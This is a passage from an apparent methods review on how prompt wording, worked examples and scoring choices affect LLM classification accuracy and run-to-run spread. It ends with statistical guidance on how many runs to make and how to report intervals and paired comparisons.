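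Adding two worked examples per label to the minimal news prompts raised the base LLaMA-3.1's text-scored accuracy from 3.5% to 74.3%. Adding them to the instruction prompts for news or film reviews changed accuracy by only about 0.1 points and the average label probabilities by less than 0.1 percentage points. Examples would normally shift those probabilities more, so the ones added to the instruction prompts may not have reached the model. This needs checking before anyone relies on the instruction-prompt result.

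### From a short instruction to a full codebook

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, turned three codebooks, the manuals that researchers write for human coders, into prompts. One task was to decide whether a chat message in an economics experiment contained a promise. The other two were to judge how many steps of strategic reasoning a message showed. The short prompt described the categories in one line, which made it roughly as detailed as the instruction prompts of Pecher and colleagues. The full prompt reproduced the codebook's background, theory and detailed rules.

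For GPT-5.4, the full prompt raised accuracy from 47.4% to 81.3% on one strategy task and from 49.6% to 81.0% on the other. Accuracy on promises, a familiar idea that needs less explanation, rose only from 73.2% to 74.2%.

Çelebi and Penczynski then varied the presentation of both prompts. Formatting changes put the same text into headings, bullet lists or plain paragraphs. Framing changes added a role, a sentence naming the type of task, or both. The table shows how many changes made a statistically significant difference to accuracy (p < 0.001).

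| Model | Formatting, short prompt | Formatting, full prompt | Framing, short prompt | Framing, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All four | 12 of 48 | 2 of 48 | 18 of 36 | 4 of 36 |

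Presentation affected accuracy far less often with the full prompt, in both large and small models. The effects had no consistent direction, so a layout that helped one model could harm another. Role framing alone never had a significant effect with the full prompt. GPT-5.4 still had three framing effects of about 3 to 4 points, all involving the sentence that names the type of task. That sentence adds information, so its effect doesn't come from wording alone.

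These counts show how often an effect was detectable, not how large it was. Çelebi and Penczynski used McNemar's test, which considers only the items that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. An even split of those items between the two prompts gives no evidence of a difference. Suppose one prompt gets 45 more of 1,494 messages right than another, a gain of 3 percentage points. This gain is significant at the 0.001 level if the two prompts differ on 100 messages, but not if they differ on 300. A given gain is therefore easier to detect when fewer answers change. If the full prompt changed fewer answers, the drop in significant effects is probably real and not the result of a weaker test.

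When the full prompt included no worked examples, paraphrasing it by translating it into Turkish or German and back changed every model's accuracy by less than 1 point. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest using this stability to test whether a prompt contains enough information. This test would catch many vague prompts, but a prompt that leads to the same wrong label in every wording would also pass.

The codebooks were also unusually good. Their categories came from formal theory, and the messages were written under fixed experimental rules. Prompts of the same length may remain sensitive to rewording when they use looser definitions and are applied to social media posts or interviews.

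Accuracy can also stay stable while many individual answers change. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a detailed prompt to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Three rewordings kept every rule and threshold but changed the sentences and the order of the sections. Their labels matched the original ones on 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of 1,000 tasks, so roughly one task in seven got a different label after rewording. The sample had equal numbers of tasks at each level of exposure, so it may contain more borderline cases than a random sample would. Some labels might also have changed if the researchers had rerun the original prompt. Studies that Çelebi and Penczynski cite found that 2% to 12% of classifications changed between repeated runs, depending on the model and task.

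### Do better prompts have more stable scores?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for a general relationship between quality and stability. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had a model write ten variants of each. The variants included paraphrases, changes of style, unrelated background, vaguer language and typing errors. A second model answered all 132,000 versions, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Across the 12,000 instructions, the mean and standard deviation of the eleven scores fitted the line

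mean = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation,

with an R² of 0.70, meaning that the standard deviation accounts for 70% of the variance in the means. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and conclude that better-performing prompts are more robust.

However, each of the 12,000 points is a different task. An easy task will get high, steady scores whatever the wording, and a hard one may get lower and more variable scores. The line therefore doesn't show that improving the prompt for a given task makes its results more stable.

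A ceiling on scores could also produce this line. Suppose the best answers to any task score about 94, and each answer falls short of that by a random amount, usually small and occasionally large. If the shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, a standard model for such amounts, their average equals their standard deviation. The mean score is then

mean = 94 − 1 × standard deviation,

which is very close to the reported line. The tasks need only differ in how far their answers typically fall short. The scale's upper limit of 100 would not be enough by itself, because ten scores of 100 and one of 1 give a mean of 91 with a standard deviation of 30. The explanation also requires most good answers to score about the same.

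The group sizes suggest that mean and spread are only weakly related for most tasks. Xie and colleagues split the tasks at the median of both measures and found 3,247 with high means and low spread. They would have found about 3,000 if the measures were unrelated, and about 4,900 if the means and standard deviations were jointly normal with an R² of 0.70. The strong overall fit probably depends on a minority of tasks where some versions failed badly.

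Xie and colleagues also rewrote prompts with more specific terms and explicit directions, and compared them with the originals on six kinds of task. This is a better test because the basic task stays the same.

| Task | Mean score: original → rewritten | Standard deviation: original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |
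| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |

The spread fell on all six. In creative writing and health, the mean fell too, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the smaller spread there. The rewritten prompts may instead have narrowed the task, leaving less room for answers to vary. In one example, a request for a function that sorts a list became a request for quicksort, a particular sorting method. The reduction in spread may not carry over to structured tasks, where the answer key already fixes the correct answer.

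The judging model saw all eleven answers to a task at once, with instructions to use the full scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences. This probably exaggerated small differences in quality. Each version of the prompt also had only one answer, so some of the spread would have appeared without any rewording.

### How scoring can create wording spread

Sclar and colleagues had already noticed that spreads were larger when a correct answer had to begin with exactly the expected text. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring. For example, a prompt may lead a model to write "the second option" instead of "B". If the scoring software marks that as wrong, measured accuracy falls even though the model chose the same answer.

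"Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs" tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the researchers first scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. They then let Gemma-2 write its answer and had another model judge whether the meaning matched the correct answer. With this method, average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

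This comparison changes the model's task as well as the method of measurement, because the model writes an answer in one condition and only ranks the options in the other. It still shows that a large apparent spread can disappear when accuracy is measured differently. A model judge isn't always necessary, since Hua and colleagues found similarly low spread on mathematics problems with a fixed scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions.

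A model judge also has its own prompt. Hua and colleagues got similar results with two different judges, but they did not vary the wording of the judges' instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 judge prompts and found that role, length and syntax did not explain how closely different models' verdicts agreed. Someone choosing a judge prompt therefore can't rely on those features to identify dependable wording.

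People also checked the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. All 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions, and at least one template gave a different result on the rest. The share of questions with differing results was 12% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and 48% on GPQA-Diamond, a very difficult science test. It was 14% on ARC-Challenge, even though Gemma-2's overall accuracy there hardly moved, so gains on some questions must have offset losses on others. A score can likewise stay steady across runs while the results on individual questions change.

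*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) shows that scoring can badly understate accuracy. They tested small models on several benchmarks with five prompt variants each, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, the scorer mainly looked for the answer letter at the start of the response. With the reasoning prompt, most responses began with a word such as "Let" or "First", and average accuracy for five models appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Searching the same responses for the final answer raised the average to 76%, and having each model add a single answer letter to its reasoning raised it to 81%.

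Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded the reasoning variant from their main measure of spread, but large differences remained. The table gives the gap between the best and worst of the other four variants for each of ten instruction-tuned models.

| Benchmark | Smallest gap | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2.8 points | 28 points | 91.6 points |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.8 | 19 | 53.8 |
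| AG News (topics) | 23.6 | 46 | 75.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.6 | 10 | 56.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 1.4 | 11 | 26.0 |

These gaps reflect changes in detail as well as wording, because one of the four variants contained three worked examples and another had no explicit instruction. Scoring may also still account for some of the gaps. The largest gap on SST-2 belongs to a model trained to reason before answering, and the standard limit of 32 tokens may have cut off its responses before it answered. Without checking the responses, it's hard to tell how much of the remaining spread comes from wrong answers.

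In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) avoided most of these problems by using software to check that every answer was a permitted value. The task was to extract facts from hospital discharge summaries. Three detailed prompts covered the same fields: one in continuous prose, one that had the model quote evidence first, and one laid out as a questionnaire. For 17 clinical facts, the permitted answers were "yes", "no" and "not documented".

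Agreement between answers to the different prompts, measured by Cohen's kappa, had a median of 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.68 for the full GPT-5.4. Of the disagreements, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Merging "no" with "not documented" raised the median kappa to 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.91 for the larger one. The answers therefore mostly agreed on whether a note reported a condition, but differed on when a missing mention counts as a "no".

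Merging categories did not help with another field, the main reason for admission, which had 47 possible values. Changing the prompt changed the answer on about one in eight notes for the larger model and about three in ten for the smaller one. The disagreements were concentrated in loosely defined categories such as "other". Switching models while keeping the prompt fixed changed the answer on nearly half of the notes.

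Some genuine sensitivity to wording therefore seems to remain even with detailed prompts and strict output checks, mainly where the categories are open to interpretation. Murin had no answer key, so a changed label may be better, worse or equally defensible. The three prompts were also more alike than independently written ones might be, because an automated procedure had revised the questionnaire to agree better with the other two. On the other hand, some of the changes on one note in eight could be ordinary run-to-run differences. Murin rules out random sampling because the temperature was 0, but hosted models can still vary at that setting, and the runs were not repeated.

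### What wording spread can reveal about run spread

If a researcher runs each wording once, the variance of the scores combines two sources:

variance of single-run scores = variance between wording averages + average variance between runs.

If the total spread is small, both of its parts must therefore be small. Suppose the helpdesk company runs ten wordings of its prompt once each, at its normal settings, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The typical run spread is then probably about 2 points or less, although the true total could be nearly 4, because ten scores give only a rough estimate. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the run spread could be anything from zero to about 10.

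This reasoning only applies to the settings the researcher tested. Pecher and colleagues, Çelebi and Penczynski, Hua and colleagues, Karmakar and Chatterjee, and Murin all had the models always choose the most probable token. Their results may show that a prompt is robust to rewording at temperature 0, but they give no upper bound on how much its results would vary if tokens were sampled at random.

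Always taking the most probable token can also exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose that, for the message about a double charge and a failed login, a new wording lowers the probability of the correct answer, "billing", from 60% to 45% and raises that of "login" from 30% to 48%. At temperature 0, the answer changes from "billing" every time to "login" every time. At temperature 1, the success rate falls only from 60% to 45%, and the answer varies between runs with both wordings. Rewording and random sampling can both easily change the answer when the top two are nearly tied, so the same items may often be unstable in both ways.

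Answers can also vary widely between wordings even when they barely vary between runs. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to choose 20 genes from the same experimental data, using two prompts with similar meanings. For some models, the two prompts produced lists with very little overlap, even though each prompt gave nearly the same list every time. Repeating only one of the prompts would not have shown how much the choice of genes depended on the wording.

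## Experiments on worked examples

A worked example gives a model an input with its correct answer, and the model has to infer the rule. This helps when a rule is hard to put into words, but the model may also copy irrelevant features of the example. The hospital-comment and causal-map studies both compared prompts with and without examples. In the first, examples mostly narrowed the range across runs, and in the second, they made the links more precise but less complete. The studies below examine in more detail what examples do and how much their effect depends on which ones the prompt contains.

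### What a model can learn or copy

The helpdesk prompt's two examples, one labelled billing and one labelled login, show that the answer should be a single category name, but they give little guidance on difficult messages. An example near the boundary between two categories can give more. Suppose the company adds "You charged me twice and now I can't log in" with the answer "billing". The model could infer that the first problem mentioned decides the category, or that payment problems take priority. Both rules fit the example, but they give different answers for "I can't log in, and you charged me twice".

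A model may also copy how often each label appears in the examples. If eight of ten examples are labelled "billing", it may answer "billing" too often. In a multiple-choice test, it may favour option A if that was the right answer in most of the examples. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) cites work by Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, who found that reordering the same examples can substantially change accuracy.

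Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) present evidence in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* that format is a large part of what models learn from a worked example. They started with a prompt that used a long worked example to show how to turn programming requests into logical expressions. Software then deleted pieces of the example as long as the model's output on two test inputs stayed the same. Over six models and two temperatures, it could delete 65% of the characters on average. Notes on how one request related to the previous one were the easiest to remove. Labels such as "P1" and the text of the individual constraints survived more often.

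The task uses an unusual notation that a model is unlikely to guess, so format probably matters more here than in most labelling tasks. A shortened example may also work for only one model. At temperature 0, none of the other five models produced valid output with the example shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B.

### The extra choice that examples bring

Unlike a bare prompt, a prompt with examples requires choosing which ones to include, how many and in what order. With 98 solved cases, there are 152,096 possible sets of three, each with six possible orders.

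Whether this choice adds to run spread depends on how the company uses the examples. If it picks one set and keeps it, the set affects average accuracy but doesn't change between runs. Suppose instead that it draws examples at random, and that half of the possible sets give every message a 90% chance of a correct answer, while the other half give 70%. If each run uses one set for all 100 messages, the variance is

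0.1² + (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)/(2 × 100) = 0.0115,

so the standard deviation is 10.7 points. If each message gets its own randomly drawn set, every message has an 80% chance overall, and the standard deviation is only 4 points. Average accuracy is 80% either way. With one set per run, an unlucky choice harms every message at once, but with a new set per message, good and bad choices mostly cancel out.

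### Twenty sets of three examples

In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) measured how much the choice of examples matters. The task was to extract pairs such as "date" and its value from the text of scanned forms. Every prompt contained three solved forms, and Anvari tried 20 different sets with two models on the same 47 test forms. A formula based on features such as length and the number of fields sorted the candidate forms by complexity. No form appeared in more than one set.

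The score in this table measures how closely the words of each extracted value match the correct value. A missing field scores zero. The table shows the average over forms, out of 100.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B: mean (range across sets) | Llama 3 8B: mean (range across sets) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 35.9 |
| Three simple forms | 51.5 (48.5–54.0) | 55.3 (53.1–58.2) |
| Three forms of medium complexity | 57.9 (53.7–61.8) | 58.3 (55.3–63.2) |
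| Three complex forms | 55.1 (53.0–56.7) | 57.0 (52.2–60.4) |
| One of each | 54.4 (53.2–56.0) | 58.2 (54.7–60.0) |

The models always chose the most probable token, so these ranges measure spread across example sets, not across repeated runs. Combining all the sets gives a standard deviation of 3.3 points for Qwen and 2.7 for Llama.

For Llama, even the worst set of examples scored 16 points higher than no examples, so the choice of set matters much less than whether to include one. Qwen averaged 54.7 over all sets, slightly below its score without examples, and individual sets ranged from 7 points worse to 7 points better. All five sets of simple forms lowered its score. A researcher who tested only one set could have concluded that examples help Qwen, harm it or make no difference.

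The complexity of the examples clearly mattered for Qwen. For Llama, the differences between the four kinds of set are small enough to be due to chance. Some of the remaining spread may also be specific to these 47 forms. If every set were equally good on average, but each shifted the score on a given form by about 22 points in either direction, the average over 47 forms would still vary by about 3 points (22/√47), so the best set here might be only average on new forms. Anvari ran each set in only one order, so the effect of order is unknown.

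One set of three complex example forms failed for a different reason. It was so long that Qwen's input limit cut off part of the test form in all 47 cases, and Anvari left it out of the averages.

More examples did not reliably help. In another series of prompts on the same forms, Llama scored 35.9, 55.7, 58.7 and 58.1 with zero, one, two and three examples, while Qwen scored 55.2, 54.3, 54.1 and 56.0. On shop receipts, where the key has only four fields, one example raised the share of fields that Llama returned under the right name from 65% to almost 100%. The prompt had already listed those four fields, so the example probably showed Llama how to present its answer.

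### Choosing examples to match each report

A company can also choose new examples for every item. Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (*Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, 2026) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 extract facts from 947 Dutch reports written at a memory clinic. They randomly split the reports in half ten times, each time taking examples from one half and testing the model on the other.

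Each prompt with examples contained three solved reports, chosen in one of four ways. The random method drew new examples for every test report. The fixed method used one hand-picked set for the whole split. The other two methods picked the reports most similar to the test report, one by wording and the other by a numerical representation of meaning. The table shows accuracy on the number of infarcts, which are areas of tissue killed by a blocked blood supply. The last column is estimated from the published intervals.

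| Examples | Accuracy (95% interval) | Approximate standard deviation across splits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% (63–68) | 1.1 points |
| Random for each report | 73% (68–78) | 2.1 |
| One hand-picked set per split | 76% (68–85) | 3.6 |
| Most similar wording | 81% (77–85) | 1.7 |
| Most similar meaning | 78% (74–83) | 1.9 |

Examples with similar wording raised accuracy by 15 points, and the interval widened from 5 points to 8. The interval does not measure run spread, because the model always chose the most probable token and each split had one pass. It measures uncertainty about the average when both the test reports and the pool of examples change. Mouheb and colleagues widened the intervals to allow for the overlap between splits. With their correction, the interval extends about 2.4 standard deviations to each side of the mean:

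2.26 × √(1/10 + 1) ≈ 2.4.

For similar wording, the larger spread could easily be chance. Testing on a random half of 947 reports would by itself give a standard deviation of about 1.5 points at 66% accuracy and 1.3 points at 81%. The two observed standard deviations are close to these values, and ten splits are too few to show whether one is really larger than the other.

The hand-picked sets, however, had a standard deviation more than three times that of the prompt without examples, and they also had the widest interval on each of the other four lesion counts. The likely reason, as in the helpdesk calculation, is that all the reports in a split shared the same three examples, so a poor set affected all of them. The other methods gave each report its own examples. Selection by hand still produced a higher average accuracy than random selection, but its accuracy varied more.

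Most of the gain seems to come from learning when to answer "zero" and when to answer "missing", which means that the report didn't give a number of infarcts. Confusing the two was the usual mistake. When both the model and the answer key gave a number, they almost always agreed, even without examples. In Murin's discharge summaries, there was a similar confusion between "no" and "not documented". A worked example shows which convention the annotators followed, and an example worded like the report being labelled is more likely to contain the same kind of omission.

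Format errors explain little of the improvement. Every output was readable, but the model sometimes returned an empty record because it did not recognise the text as a radiology report. This happened about 13 times per split without examples and twice with similarly worded examples. The difference of 11 reports, out of about 474, can account for at most 2.3 points of the 15-point improvement.

The method needs many solved cases to choose from. Each split had about 470 annotated reports, and a team with only ten would often find none similar to the report at hand.

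### When one example makes the output readable

Format errors had a much larger effect in an experiment with a very small model. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model read 300 accident narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board and list safety concepts in eight categories, such as events, human factors and environmental factors. The model had to answer in JSON, a format that software can read. If the software couldn't read a response, every concept in that narrative counted as missed.

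The researchers used F1, which combines precision and recall. With *TP* correct concepts, *FP* wrong ones and *FN* missed ones,

F1 = 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

With no examples, F1 was 3.72%. One example raised it to 30.75%.

| | No examples | One example | Four fixed examples | Four similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable responses, of 300 | 71 | 256 | 272 | 268 |
| Concept F1 (95% interval) | 3.7% (2.5–5.0) | 30.8% (28.6–32.9) | 31.5% (29.7–33.3) | 32.3% (30.4–34.1) |
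| Human factors found, of 212 | 5 | 0 | 32 | 7 |
| Environmental factors found, of 394 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Adding an example cut the number of responses that reached the length limit from 213 of 300 to 38. The number of correct concepts rose about tenfold, from 80 to 825. Readable responses became 3.6 times as common and contained on average 2.9 times as many correct concepts, so the improvement in format accounts for slightly more than half of the increase on a multiplicative scale. This split is approximate because the readable responses with and without an example cover different narratives.

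The 95% interval for F1 widened from 2.5 points to 4.3 as the average rose. It shows how much F1 would vary with a different sample of narratives. Nanyonga and colleagues did not repeat any runs, and the model always output the most probable token.

If the model did sample its answers, format failures could considerably widen the spread across runs, because one formatting error removes all the correct concepts in a response at once. The misread rule in the helpdesk example spoiled whole runs in a similar way.

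On 35 of the narratives, every response from a larger model, Qwen3-8B, was readable, and one example raised its concept F1 only from 46.3% to 51.4%. On the same narratives, one example raised the small model's score from 3.4% to 35.7%. Without examples, Qwen3-8B's readable responses still did not follow the required format for recording which concept led to which, and its F1 for those links was zero. One example raised it to 34.6%.

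The small model also seems to have missed the kinds of factors that its examples left out. The single example listed no human or environmental factors. Given that example, the model found none of the 212 human factors and one of the 394 environmental factors. It had found more without any example, even though far fewer of its responses were readable. The four fixed examples together listed four human factors and one environmental factor, while the sets chosen for similarity averaged about two of each. The model did better on human factors with the fixed set and on environmental factors with the similar ones. Nanyonga and colleagues point out that they did not separately vary which factors the examples covered, so this may not be the cause.

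The number of events the model listed fits the same explanation. Every available example listed exactly one event, but the answer key averages 4.3 per narrative. The published precision and recall imply that, with four fixed examples, the model listed 281 events in 272 readable responses, or 1.03 per response. About 86% of these were correct, but a model that lists one event per narrative can't find more than about a quarter of the events in the answer key. Examples with several events each might have improved the score more than additional examples of the same kind.

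### Examples that made a medical model worse

Examples can also lower accuracy when the model already knows the format. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Accuracy fell from 47.6% with a direct question to 35.7% when they added three solved questions to the prompt. With the examples, the model chose option A for 76% of the questions, up from 46%, although option A was correct for only 32%.

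They measured this preference as position bias, the average gap between how often the model chose each option and how often that option was correct:

bias = ¼ Σ |share of answers − share of correct answers|,

where the sum runs over the four options. They report that it rose from 0.137 to 0.472. Their published answer shares don't give these values. Putting the shares into the formula gives 0.069 and 0.219, but that is still roughly a threefold increase.

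With examples, the model chose B for 12% of the questions, C for 7% and D for 5%. Even if all of those answers were right and it also chose A whenever A was correct, it would score only 56%. Always answering A would score 32%, just 3.5 points below the model's actual accuracy.

It is unclear why the examples had this effect. The model may have copied the position of the correct answers in the solved questions, or the longer prompt may have strengthened a preference for A that it already had. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe tests with balanced answers and reordered examples that could help separate these explanations, but report no results from these tests. They also call the examples "curated" in one place and randomly sampled in another.

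The 95% interval for accuracy with examples is 34.3% to 37.0%, which reflects the number of questions. The model answered each question once at temperature 0, so the study did not measure how accuracy varies across runs or example sets. Position bias does not measure this variation either, because a model that always answered A would have a large bias but give identical results on every run.

### Why some examples work better than others

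In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of such differences. They used 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving the opposite of a word. Some prompts described the task in an instruction, while others only gave examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

Accuracy varied widely among both instruction prompts and example prompts. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on opposites differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison of ten models and plot results for eight, but they don't calculate which style varies more. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the instruction prompts differed in wording, while the example prompts could differ in both the choice and the number of examples. The spread for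 both styles is across prompts, not repeated runs.

To find the cause, they examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. They translated each head's output into the words it made most likely. Some heads produced words that described the task. Given "The capital city of Japan is", one such head's top words were variants of "cities", while other heads produced the answer. On average, 73% of the task-describing heads for a given task were the same for both prompt styles.

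Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads and activated them more strongly. Adding examples generally had the same effect, and in 14 of the 17 tasks the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy. This correlation is partly a result of the method, because Yang and colleagues had identified the heads from prompts that gave correct answers.

Their interventions provide stronger evidence. They recorded the heads' average output on prompts that conveyed the task, then inserted it while the model read a prompt with no task, such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the performance, depending on the task. Recordings from instructions and from examples both worked, but recordings from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. Amplifying the heads also led the model to answer correctly on some prompts that had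 failed.

A weak task signal therefore seems to be one cause of the differences between prompts, though only a small one for some tasks. It might also increase the spread in accuracy across runs, since a model that gives two tasks similar probability could switch between them from run to run. Yang and colleagues' experiments did not test this, and they used tasks much simpler than reading a medical report.

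They also found that a correct example can suggest the wrong task. One prompt was meant to make the model name a product's maker: "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country of origin. Prompts with this pair activated the heads for "company" less and those for "country" more. The helpdesk message about a double charge is ambiguous in the same way, because it fits two rules. Adding "I can't log in, and you charged me twice" with its correct label would rule one out.

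## How to report accuracy and reliability together

The helpdesk company can compare its bare and rich prompts by running each one repeatedly and saving each message's result to a file. Every measure in this section comes from that file, and the same procedure works for any structured task.

### Before the first run

The company first fixes everything it isn't testing: the 100 messages and their labels, the exact model name, the settings, and the rule for counting an answer as correct. It then records each answer on its own line in the file, with the message, prompt, wording, run number, time, full response and score. It also records failed requests this way, because they were much more common with the short prompt in Kassis's experiment.

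Runs of the two prompts should alternate instead of being grouped in separate blocks, so that if the provider changes the model halfway through, the change affects both about equally. Saving full responses also helps detect caching, since ten long responses that match word for word are suspicious.

If a model judges the answers, variation in its judgments also affects the scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) repeated one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a test of AI agents that use software tools, 23 times on the same 95 tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Both the agent and the judge varied between runs, and the judge wrote a new list of key points for each task every time. Scoring one saved set of answers several times would show how much of the spread comes from the judge.

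That standard deviation also exceeds 4.7 points, the highest value expected from 95 independent tasks with an average accuracy of 69.4%. Some tasks may have succeeded or failed together, but with only 23 runs, the excess could be chance.

### Choosing the number of runs

*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) recommends deciding first how precise the average must be, for example within 2 points at 90% confidence. A small pilot then gives the standard deviation between runs, *s*, and the number of runs follows from it:

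runs needed = (*z* × *s* / margin)²,

where *z* is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. The rich prompt's standard deviation is 4.1 points, so the company needs (1.645 × 4.1 / 2)² ≈ 11.4, or 12 runs.

The company doesn't know the 4.1 in advance, though. If it makes five pilot runs and happens to observe exactly 4.1, the true value could still be anywhere from 2.5 to 12 points, and the number of runs needed anywhere from 5 to 98. Item-level results give a much better estimate. For a message that comes out right in a share *p̂* of *R* runs, Zhou and colleagues estimate its variance as

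*R*/(*R* − 1) × *p̂*(1 − *p̂*).

Without the first factor, three runs would understate the variance by a third on average. With it, three pilot runs of the rich prompt would usually give a standard deviation of 3.8 to 4.4 points and a run count of 10 to 14. This method works only if errors on different messages are independent, so the company should still check the result against the spread of its run scores.

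Some researchers instead add runs until the average settles. In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), a model rated one image 5,000 times. The error of the average fell in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of runs. The curve looked nearly flat from about 50 runs, so the researchers used 50 for every image. But the curve has no natural stopping point, since going from 50 runs to 200 still halves the error. Whether that matters depends on the precision the researcher needs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) accepts either a power analysis or convergence as a justification for the number of runs. Convergence is convincing only if the researcher chose the tolerance beforehand.

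Rare bad runs require a different calculation. If one run in five goes badly wrong, the company needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run, and it needs 59 if the rate is one in twenty.

### A sample results table

Suppose the company makes ten runs with each prompt. The bare prompt gets 40 messages right every time. The rich prompt's scores, from lowest to highest, are 61, 64, 65, 67, 68, 68, 70, 71, 72 and 74. The table gives each result with an interval in brackets.

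| | Bare prompt | Rich prompt | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 40% (no variation seen) | 68% (65–71) | Long-run average on these 100 messages |
| Mean accuracy | 40% (31–50) | 68% (63–73) | Average on new messages of the same kind |
| Median run | 40% (no variation seen) | 68% (64–72) | Typical run on these messages |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0 (no variation seen) | 3.9 points (2.7–7.2) | Run spread on these messages |
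| Worst of ten runs | 40% (no variation seen) | 61% (57–66) | Worst of ten further runs on these messages |
| All-10-correct rate | 40% (31–50) | 24% (17–33) | New messages of the same kind |

Mean accuracy needs two rows, one estimating accuracy on these 100 messages and the other on new messages. The first interval depends only on how much the ten scores vary. The second depends on how much success rates differ between messages. Those rates have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the standard error is 0.26/√100, or 2.6 percentage points.

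With ten runs, the median's interval spans the second-lowest to the second-highest score, which gives about 98% confidence without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The interval for the worst run depends on that assumption, and it is somewhat too narrow because it is calculated as if the observed mean and standard deviation were exact.

All ten runs of the bare prompt scored 40%, but other runs could score differently. If 26% of runs did, there would still be about a 5% chance of ten runs all scoring 40%, so 26% is a reasonable upper limit to report.

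*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering, asks for most of the same information: average quality, a measure of stability, confidence intervals, the number of runs, the stopping rule and the budget. It lets researchers choose between the standard deviation, coefficient of variation and interquartile range. The standard deviation is the safest of the three, because the other two can hide instability.

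Someone who later repeats the test once shouldn't expect a score between 65% and 71%, because that interval describes the average. The 95% interval for a single new run is

68 ± 2.26 × 3.94 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 59% to 77%.

Comparing single runs with a confidence interval for the average can make sound results look irreproducible. With 30 repeat runs, the 95% interval for the average would exclude about 70% of single runs from the same distribution. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), 21 of the values from one earlier study fell outside the 95% interval from repeated runs, though the trends were similar. If the earlier values came from single runs and the interval described an average, many of them would have fallen outside even if the results were reproducible.

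### Comparing prompts on the same messages

The rich prompt's average is 28 points higher than the bare prompt's. To estimate the gain on new messages, the company could treat the two averages as coming from separate samples, with standard errors of 4.9 and 2.6 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(4.9² + 2.6²) ≈ 5.5 points, and the interval is 28 ± 11 points.

The company tested both prompts on the same messages, however, so it can subtract one prompt's success rate from the other's for each message. The rich prompt's success rate is about 0.05 lower on each easy message and 0.5 higher on each hard one. Using these per-message differences reduces the standard error of the average difference from 5.5 points to 3.0, which narrows the interval to 28 ± 6 points.

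Wang gives a similar example for comparing models on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If the analysis treats the two models' scores as separate samples, a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant. Comparing answers question by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

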